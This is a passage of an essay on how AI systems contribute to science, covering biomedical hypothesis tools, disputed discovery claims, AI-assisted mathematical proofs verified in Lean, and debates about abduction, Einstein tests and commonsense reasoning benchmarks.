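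Scientists combine language models with specialized ones. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialized models. They found that scientists use language models mostly for general analysis, coding and writing, and specialized models for predictions and data within a field. A language model can also run the specialized ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Claude designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target by running open-source design and prediction programs, using up to $10,000 of computing per target.

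A dog's cancer vaccine shows how this combination can help someone outside biology. Paul Conyngham, a technology entrepreneur in Sydney, had a rescue dog, Rosie, with advanced mast cell cancer. A personalized cancer vaccine trains the immune system to recognize altered proteins produced by a particular tumor's mutations. Information Age reports that Conyngham paid a university laboratory to sequence the tumor's DNA, then asked a chatbot how scientists design such vaccines and how to turn a list of mutations into targets. He used ChatGPT to identify targets and AlphaFold to predict the shapes of the proteins, according to The Scientist. Fortune (2026) reports that Pall Thordarson, who directs the RNA Institute at the University of New South Wales, then used Conyngham's data to develop the vaccine in less than two months.

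University staff did the sequencing, mutation analysis and manufacturing, according to Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026). The chatbot mainly guided a data scientist through a procedure that cancer researchers had already worked out. That is useful, and Rosie's vaccine was new, but making it did not require a new explanation of her disease. A single dog with no untreated comparison also cannot show whether the vaccine worked.

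Specialized AI has got further with a medicine for people. Insilico Medicine was looking for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes how the company's software mined published text and other data, estimated each candidate drug target's chance of success and selected a protein called TNIK. Cancer researchers already knew the protein, but it was not an established target for this disease.

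The resulting drug, rentosertib, reached a phase 2 trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so the benefit is uncertain. Still, choosing a target is the step closest to explanation, and software proposed one good enough for a drug aimed at it to be tested in patients.

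### Hypotheses that laboratories have tested

Several systems built on language models have proposed biological ideas that people then tested. Google's Co-Scientist is a team of Gemini agents that generate hypotheses, compare them in a tournament and refine them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that the system helped identify existing drugs, and combinations of drugs, that might treat acute myeloid leukemia. Laboratory tests on cells supported some of these candidates, but many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish never help a patient.

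Co-Scientist also worked on a problem closer to what Larson had in mind. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London were studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by using parts of viruses, and wanted to know how the same kind had got into very different species. They gave Co-Scientist a summary of the problem and some earlier papers. Two days later, its top hypothesis was that the DNA takes tails from many different viruses, which lets it enter many kinds of bacteria.

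Penadés's team had already confirmed this by experiment but had not published it, so Co-Scientist could not have looked it up. Much of the answer was in print, though. The team had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the remaining step was to see that tails from different viruses would explain the range of species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that the parts of the answer had all been published separately and that the system had put them together. This counts as hypothesis generation, but people had already identified the problem and found most of the clues.

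FutureHouse, a nonprofit research group, gave its system Robin less to start with. In 2025 its researchers asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and listed drugs that might help. People ran the experiments, and Robin analyzed the results and suggested the next round. Robin eventually identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan, which made the cells clear more debris in the laboratory.

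By 2015 other scientists had linked the proteins that ripasudil blocks to macular degeneration, so the idea of using it for this disease was close to published work, though the researchers believed that nobody had proposed it before. Robin completed Peirce's cycle, since it used the first results to revise its guesses. Its work has not yet shown that the drug improves anyone's eyesight.

In the Virtual Lab, the Stanford data scientist James Zou and colleagues asked a team of language-model agents to design antibodies or similar molecules that would bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose to modify four existing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, using a series of specialized programs that included AlphaFold. Of the 92 nanobodies that people made and tested, two bound better to recent variants while still binding to the original virus. That 2% success rate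 is fine when a laboratory can test the whole batch at once, but it would be far too low if each design needed its own clinical trial.

### The Claude enzyme dispute

A more recent claim is harder to assess. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reported that Claude agents at the company's new biology laboratory had found an enzyme system with only high-level direction from its scientists. The system has repeated stretches of DNA like those of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind modern gene editing, but its function is still unknown.

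Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the agents found the pattern in the genetic code of viruses. The 950 agents worked for 21 hours. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article from MIT Technology Review, reports that the enzyme was already known and that Anthropic said only the pattern around it was new. Some biologists objected that odd clusters of genes and repeats are often easy to find, and that the real discovery is working out what they do.

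The history of CRISPR supports them. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others reported that the stretches of DNA between the repeats matched DNA from viruses. Bacteria that kept a record of past infections would have such matches, so the researchers suspected an immune system, and experiments confirmed it two years later. Inferring an immune system from the matching DNA was the abduction. Claude's agents have found something that needs explaining, as the Japanese researchers had in 1987.

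Even the pattern may not be new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the pattern matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, which Anthropic denies. Even if his team found the pattern first, the agents may still have found it independently. Outsiders cannot easily check, because they can search published text, the usual source of contamination, but not users' private conversations.

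RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted disputes like this. It argued that correct findings are fairly easy to produce but interesting ones are hard, and that experts would disagree about novelty and credit.

### More ideas than experiments

Many scientists who use AI models say they are short of time to test the hypotheses the models produce, which suggests that models can come up with plausible ones. Codreanu and colleagues also surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. In 44% of cases, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

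The survey has limits. It recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. It also relied on the scientists' own reports, and Google, which sells AI, took part in the research. Most importantly, the researchers did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Codreanu suspects many are worth considering, but a backlog also grows when a model produces plausible ideas that are wrong.

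It is also unclear how many of the ideas came from AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked it what to investigate. Those developing a specific research question typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

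The Cambridge vaccine shows how little time faster design work can save. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the designs were ready in June. The first human trial ended in September 2024, and its results came out in June 2026. An AI that designed the antigen in an afternoon would have saved at most five months out of more than six years. The actual saving would have been smaller, because the design relied on antibody structures that other laboratories had to measure first.

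Automating the experiments would help more but is difficult. Zou told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Even with full automation, finding out whether a vaccine still protects people after two years would take at least two years.

Better inference can reduce the number of experiments needed to make a discovery. Suppose a laboratory has 200 plausible hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and can test 10 a year. If it picks at random, it will find one true hypothesis every two years on average. If a good judge can rank them so that three of the first ten are true, the laboratory will find three in the first year with the same equipment. Choosing well matters much more in medicine, where roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. These drugs often fail because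 their designers misunderstood the disease, even though the drugs act as intended.

So part of the remaining problem is still inference, but it is mainly selecting hypotheses rather than generating them, which was Larson's emphasis. Some evidence suggests that AI pulls scientists towards cautious choices. Gamble reports that about half of those surveyed said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, although most also said it had made research agendas broader and more ambitious. The first finding fits Larson's prediction that data-driven systems would reinforce existing theories, but scientists may also be choosing the projects that AI can speed up most.

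Training a model to choose better is difficult because biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer, so the model has few results to learn from. In mathematics, a system can check huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost. A failed drug trial may mean that the target was wrong, the dose was too low or the patients were too ill to benefit, and someone has to work out which before the result can improve the next guess. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI systems, but that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

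## New proofs and new scientific theories

AI's biggest discoveries have come in mathematics, where checking an idea takes far less work than in biology. A model also cannot have memorized a proof that nobody had written, so contamination is not a concern.

### What AI has proved

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12 such pairs. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that nobody could do much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, so the advantage over n grows as a power of n. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the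 ordinary whole numbers. Mathematicians checked the model's proof and rewrote it for other readers. Nobody yet knows the exact maximum.

An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that two problems can be solved in fewer steps than computer scientists had thought possible. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the usual methods take about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two places in a network of n places, which usually takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and had used this to argue that many other problems are hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

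The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps (1,000,000^0.0008 ≈ 1.011), ignoring any extra overhead in the new method. The result matters because it removes the support for a large body of other work.

Between these two results, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem that helped to change Patel's forecasts. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) dates the announcement to September 8. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI's solution shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time if an outside force pushes the fluid. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made heavy use of AI to prove that this can happen without any outside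 force.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis says, every s at which the function equals zero has real part ½. These zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A classical formula estimates that there are about 78,627 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, an error of 129. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the error at that point is below about 550, and that it never grows much faster than the square root of x as x increases.

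*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the proof. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave's height depends on the zero's real part. At x = 10¹², the wave is on the scale of a million for a zero with real part 0.5 and 16 million for one with real part 0.6. The hard part of the proof shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a limit slightly larger than √x throughout long stretches of numbers. A zero with real part above ½ would push a sum over that limit, so no such zero can exist. There are also none with real part below ½, because each would have a mirror image above ½.

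Alpöge did a good deal of the work. By his own account, he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for applying them to the primes. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument and got well ahead of him, and he released the result before he had fully mastered it. This was much closer to a collaboration than some other recent results. According to a summary in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

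The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had written and vetted earlier. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that he ran a separate check on all 175,187 files and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

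There is no serious doubt that the proof is correct, but understanding it is taking longer. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last. Alpöge could have produced a version in ordinary mathematical language, but it would have run to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, which still rests on 13 unproved hypotheses. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that builds on a simplified version of the proof, but it leaves out the hardest estimate.

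An AI proof can be easier to follow than this. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which confines the zeros to a narrower region but not necessarily to the line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through that proof.

### Can a proof contain a new idea?

These results show more than deduction, which Larson never denied to computers. Although every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, finding a proof is a different task from checking one. The person or program looking for a proof has to guess which objects to study and which route might work, and the axioms don't specify either.

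A smaller problem shows this clearly because its solution is short. A set of whole numbers, such as 6, 10 and 15, is primitive if no member divides another. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi asked whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of a primitive set can be more than slightly above 1 when all the members are large. The best earlier bound was about 1.4. In 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the answer is no.

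Work on such sums had started in the same way since the 1930s. Mathematicians replaced each term with a density, the share of all whole numbers that are multiples of a of a particular kind. This seemed natural, but it made the final bound less sharp. The model skipped that step and used the von Mangoldt function Λ, which number theorists have known for more than a century. Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. For every whole number n,

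sum of Λ(q) over all q that divide n = log n.

For n = 12, only the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute, giving log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12.

The argument is easiest to follow as a random walk down through the whole numbers. The walk goes from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, and by the formula above these probabilities add up to 1. Each number on the walk is a multiple of all the later ones, so the walk can land on a primitive set at most once. The chances of landing on each of the set's members therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk starts from a suitably chosen, very large random number, its chance of landing on a large number a is almost exactly 1/(a log a). So the original sum cannot be much more than 1.

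The model could not have retrieved the decision to leave out the usual first step, because the published work took that step for granted. A critic such as Kambhampati could still call the proof retrieval, since every ingredient was in textbooks, but if a graduate student had left out that step, mathematicians would have said the student had a good idea.

The Riemann proof seems to contain a bolder idea. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. He constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for m of them, there can be at most d/m solutions. Applying this method to the primes faces an obstacle, because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and there is no ordinary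 way to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To control the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links. Alpöge had set up the analogy, but he considered this suggestion astonishing.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador is less impressed by the method, which he likens in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* to the brute-force search with which Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. He writes that a proof is one path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and that an AI that has read the literature of every field can search more widely than any person. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, with an effective number of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed between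 fields. These numbers are rough because a program sorted the steps using only the names of files and results.

Breadth probably helped, but "brute force" cannot be the whole explanation, because there are far too many possible paths. A hundred-step argument with only ten choices at each step would have 10¹⁰⁰ paths, and this argument has far more than a hundred steps. A search that large can succeed only if something steers it towards promising paths, and Larson thought nobody could program the ability to choose what is worth trying.

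Zador also recalls two predictions by Tao. In March 2026, Tao expected that solving such a problem would take either new mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. In October, he thought that it needed something beyond current AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The October prediction proved wrong within weeks. The March one may have been right, because the proof seems to connect distant areas in a new way, though it apparently needed no new type of mathematics.

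A correct proof may still teach people little. Zador writes that many mathematicians call such proofs sterile because they settle a question without explaining the answer. The accompanying text can also mislead readers. Torres reports that three researchers compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. A passing check on the Lean version therefore did not verify the written proof.

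### Zahavy: Einstein had almost nothing to learn from

People chose all these problems, often decades ago, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. A new scientific theory starts without a chosen problem or an agreed standard for solving it. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who worked on the company's mathematics system AlphaProof, thinks language models cannot produce such a theory. In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), he grants that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but argues that neither could have produced Einstein's general theory of relativity.

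Induction needs data that the current theory gets wrong, and there was hardly any when Einstein developed general relativity. Newton's law of gravity was extremely accurate. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century, or about one degree in 8,400 years, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost none to reduce, so nothing would have led it to a new theory of space and time, and it would more likely have added Vulcan. The measurements that best confirmed Einstein's theory, such as the bending of starlight near the sun, came years after he published it.

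Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because it starts from axioms and Einstein's achievement was to find new ones. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly have derived the final equations if given Einstein's assumptions. It might even have saved him time. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, but lost two years because they mistakenly concluded that these did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

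The remaining step is the "jump" from experience to axioms, which Zahavy identifies with abduction. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all appear to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. He also said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Zahavy infers that the jump depends on simulating physical experience, and that a language model cannot do this because it only has text. He proposes giving AI an interactive world model, in which it could, for example, cut an elevator's cable and see what happens.

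### Does the argument work?

Zahavy is right that prediction error is a poor guide to what needs explaining. Physicists knew that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory, this requires two separate quantities to be equal: how strongly gravity pulls on an object and how hard the object is to accelerate. Experiments had shown that the two agree to about one part in a billion, but the theory gives no reason why they should. In Peirce's terms, this agreement was a surprising fact that would be a matter of course if gravity and acceleration were the same thing. A system that only compared predictions with measurements would have found no error, and so no reason to look for an explanation.

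A language model, however, learns to predict text, and physicists had written a great deal about what bothered them in theories that worked. Ernst Mach had already attacked the idea that unaccelerated observers have a special status, and this influenced Einstein. Physicists also knew that Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance, while electromagnetism works through fields. Zahavy concedes that an AI searching the literature for contradictions might have found such a conflict. So the signal he says was missing was absent from the astronomical data, but there were signs of trouble in the literature. He replies that spotting a contradiction is easier than finding the right way to resolve it, which is true but is no longer an argument about a lack of data.

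Zahavy's claim that AI "lacks the mechanism" for abduction also conflicts with one of his own examples. He says ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, since each has too few examples for induction and no stated rule for deduction. Yet AI systems have largely solved the ARC grid puzzles. Zahavy adds that these puzzles leave out the physical simulation, but that supports only the much smaller claim that models lack a particular source of hypotheses.

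The case for that smaller claim depends heavily on how Einstein described his own thinking. Even if he found the idea through an imagined sensation, someone else might have found it instead by looking for an explanation of why the two quantities are equal.

The proofs from 2026 do not directly refute Zahavy, because he limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He says that mathematics also requires a jump, but that the simulation would take place in the "abstract landscape of formal systems". If the plan for the Riemann proof counts as such a jump, a language model made part of it without any senses; otherwise, he needs to explain what would count. Either way, nobody has shown that a model can replace a physical theory that seems to be working.

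### Einstein tests

The obvious experiment is to give an AI only what physicists knew in 1905 or 1915 and see what it does. In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel and three other researchers proposed rules for a test of this kind, the Einstein Test. A committee picks a past breakthrough without telling the system's developers which one. The system learns only from knowledge that predates the breakthrough. The testers then describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, and the system can request the results of any experiment that was possible then. It passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or better.

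It is hard to describe the problem without giving away the answer. For example, the proposal suggests asking a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. Einstein derived it from his theory, so asking about it would be a large hint. The problem is worse for general relativity, because very few people thought that gravity needed a new theory, and a committee that asked for one would have taken the first step for the system.

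People have already built language models that could take such a test. Michael Hla trained a small one on text from before 1900, then described to it experiments that later led to quantum theory and relativity. Much of what the model wrote made little sense, but it sometimes stated that light consists of definite quantities of energy. It also suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model cannot reach.

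That result is intriguing, but it doesn't amount to passing the test. Hla knew which sentences to look for, and a model that produces many confused statements will occasionally produce one that resembles a famous theory. Einstein also recognized which of his ideas mattered and spent years working out the consequences. A fair test would count the wrong answers too and ask the model to choose its best idea before anyone who knows the history sees the list.

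Talkie-1930 is larger, with 13 billion weights, and its developers used only text that was supposed to date from before 1931. Some later information got in anyway, and the model could produce a few facts about the Second World War. This is hard to prevent because libraries misdate some books, and new editions of old books have modern introductions and footnotes. If just one in a million of Talkie's roughly 260 billion training tokens came from a later date, that would be 260,000 tokens, enough for two novels or a textbook on relativity. Developers can also let in modern knowledge afterwards if they use a current model to train the old-fashioned one to answer questions or to grade its replies.

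So a success might come from a leak. A failure is just as hard to interpret, because the model may be too small, and larger models have often solved problems that smaller ones could not. Developers cannot easily build a much larger period model, because far less text survives from before 1930 than exists on the web today, and much of it contains scanning errors.

Scientists can avoid these problems in two ways. They can give a current model a problem they have solved but not published, as Penadés's team did with Co-Scientist, though that works only for discoveries of ordinary size. Or they can ask for a theory that nobody has yet, which the proposal for the Einstein Test includes as a later stage. Leaks could not affect that test, but confirming the answer might take decades of experiments.

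### Physics that nobody has written about

Researchers can also invent a world with laws that no textbook describes. In July 2026, one team tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three such worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. Another used Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, called Decay World, had invented laws in four areas of physics. The models had to find the pattern in observations, state it as a law, use it to make predictions and review their own work. The team started a new session for each stage, so a model could not rely on its earlier conversation.

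| World | Trials passed |
|---|---|
| F = mv | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 |

In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. The F = mv world illustrates how this can happen. A crate pushed with a constant force there moves at a constant speed, so pushing it for twice as long moves it twice as far. Under Newton's laws, the crate would speed up and, without friction, go four times as far. A model that answers "four times as far" correctly predicts that the crate goes farther but uses the wrong law.

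The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In every world, when a trial contained an error, the model's review failed to report it at least two-thirds of the time.

These results support Marcus's view that models are weaker away from their training data, and they suggest a practical obstacle to developing any new theory with them. Einstein had to keep reasoning within a framework that contradicted almost everything he had learned, and these models had trouble doing that even for a few questions. But they passed 12 of the 30 trials in the two simpler worlds, and a system that could only repeat known physics should have failed them all. All three models are also older than the ones used for the autumn's proofs.

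A study of planetary orbits comes closer to Zahavy's argument about induction, and he cites it himself. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet and looked for a formula that would match its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

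m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's answers implied a complicated formula that made no physical sense, and the formula changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network had learned shortcuts for continuing an orbit without learning the law that all orbits share.

This is a clear case of very good prediction without an explanation. Johannes Kepler was in a similar position in the early 1600s, when he could describe the shape and timing of the planets' orbits but did not know the law of gravity that accounts for them. However, the network was small and specialized, trained only on orbits, and nobody had trained it to find simple laws. A current language model can write down a candidate formula, run a program to compare it with the data and try again, as in the propose-and-check loop. The study is therefore evidence against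 the idea that accurate prediction must produce understanding, which Sutskever's detective-novel argument comes close to assuming, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system with tools can discover.

### Research without a set question

Most research is more ordinary than proving a famous conjecture or starting a scientific revolution, but it still requires deciding which question to ask, which result matters and when a first attempt isn't good enough. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work as a research group (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When people graded the work against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

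On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. One organization set these tasks and marked them by its own standard, so the scores may not carry over to a physics department. But the weaknesses match those in other tests. The models in AthenaBench stuck to their first suspect, and the models in the invented worlds overlooked their own errors.

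Models sometimes find things that nobody asked for. In August 2026, before the Riemann proof, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but produced a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an unintended byproduct. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. A good deal of human research also comes out of work aimed at something else. The episode suggests that models can notice when they have found something worth reporting, at least in mathematics.

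This is again easier in mathematics than in other fields. If a model overrates its own proof, Lean will reject the proof within hours. Even without Lean, readers can find faults in a proof quickly. A 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, came out on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and according to Torres, readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours. If a model overrates its own theory of gravity or reading of an experiment, this kind of correction isn't possible until somebody finds a measurement that could prove it wrong.

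## Following an everyday situation

Someone who takes a cup out of a cupboard knows without thinking that the cup has moved and the teapot has not. Programming a computer to keep track of a situation like this proved surprisingly difficult. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described part of the difficulty and called it the frame problem.

### The frame problem

The frame problem was originally about logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new color, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone carries a red object into the garden. A program with only these rules cannot conclude that the object is still red, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its color. A programmer could add a rule for every property that each action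 leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 such rules.

Researchers instead wanted a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because the rule has endless exceptions (someone might move the object into a pot of paint) and in classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers eventually developed other logics that can express it, and this technical version of the problem is more or less solved.

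Philosophers saw a wider problem in deciding which facts are relevant. If a robot moves a cup with a spoon in it, the spoon moves too. The robot can save time by updating only the facts its task involves, but then it may lose track of the spoon. The relevant facts also depend on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is clear. Hubert Dreyfus argued that a program would have to pick out the relevant features of a situation to recognize its context, but would need a wider context to pick out those features, and so on without end. Jerry Fodor compared the problem to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

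A language model can consult the whole conversation every time it produces a token, and it has no list of stored sentences to update after each event. This mostly removes the problem of keeping records up to date. The model still has to work out which facts are relevant, and these may include facts that nobody has mentioned.

### Can a model learn relevance from text?

Critics have two main reasons for doubting that AI can follow an everyday situation. One is LeCun's point that people don't write down what is obvious, which researchers call reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", so a model might learn that murder is more common than breathing. But researchers have since written large collections of commonsense facts for models to learn from, and ordinary text also contains indirect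 evidence. For example, a model could learn that people breathe from stories about what happens when they can't.

The other, more radical reason comes from Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that things are relevant only to a being with goals of its own, which living things have because they must work to stay alive. On this view, an algorithm has no such goals, so the problem of relevance never arises for it. The argument applies to all algorithms, so more text, cameras or a robot body would not help.

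Even if that is right, a model may be able to follow someone else's situation by using that person's goal. A person who asks for help washing a car has supplied the goal, and the model only has to work out what that goal requires. Jaeger and colleagues also accept that algorithms can mimic parts of what organisms do, so a good test score would not refute them. The claim that a model cannot in practice pick out what matters is easier to test.

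### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made of pronoun puzzles. He named them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used one in his 1972 thesis. The best-known begins with this sentence:

> The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.

Here "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. People see this at once because they know how objects fit into containers.

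Levesque paired the sentences to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get only one sentence of each pair right, so it will score 50%. He also excluded sentences that a program could solve by word association. For example, a puzzle about whether a racecar or a school bus was "going so fast" would be too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

In a 2016 competition on similar pronoun problems, the best of six programs scored 58%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, describes the quick progress that followed. In May 2019 Kocijan and others used a pre-trained language model to get 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and that November another team got 90.1%. Larson still made ambiguous pronouns the main example in his November 2021 talk, and Mind Matters reported that computers had "an incredibly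 hard time" with them.

Kocijan's co-authors included Marcus and two people who had helped to develop the test, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They concluded that systems had beaten it without acquiring common sense, for several reasons:

- Some of the success came from clues left in the puzzles, lenient scoring and overlap with training data. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for these in 2021, scores fell significantly.
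- A model trained on pronoun puzzles might use what it knows about sizes to interpret "it" and for nothing else.
- The puzzles covered few subjects. Only one involved reasoning about what people know of one another's beliefs.
- Models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation.

They also admitted that they had wrongly assumed a machine would need the same knowledge as a person to solve the puzzles.

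Part of this case is now dated. Elazar's analysis covered only systems trained on labeled examples, and current models explain their answers in free text. Larson conceded in 2026 that a model had answered the hard language questions in his book. The concern that AI may use knowledge in one kind of task but not another is less dated. Kocijan and colleagues observed that AI was more likely to make mistakes about a pot falling off a counter than about an abstract question such as whether machines can be conscious.

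### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four said to walk, even though he needed to bring the car.

This is closer to the qualification problem, which is how to identify everything an action requires, than to the related frame problem that online commenters connected it with. *ProRAC* (2025) traced some of language models' errors in reasoning about actions to the qualification problem.

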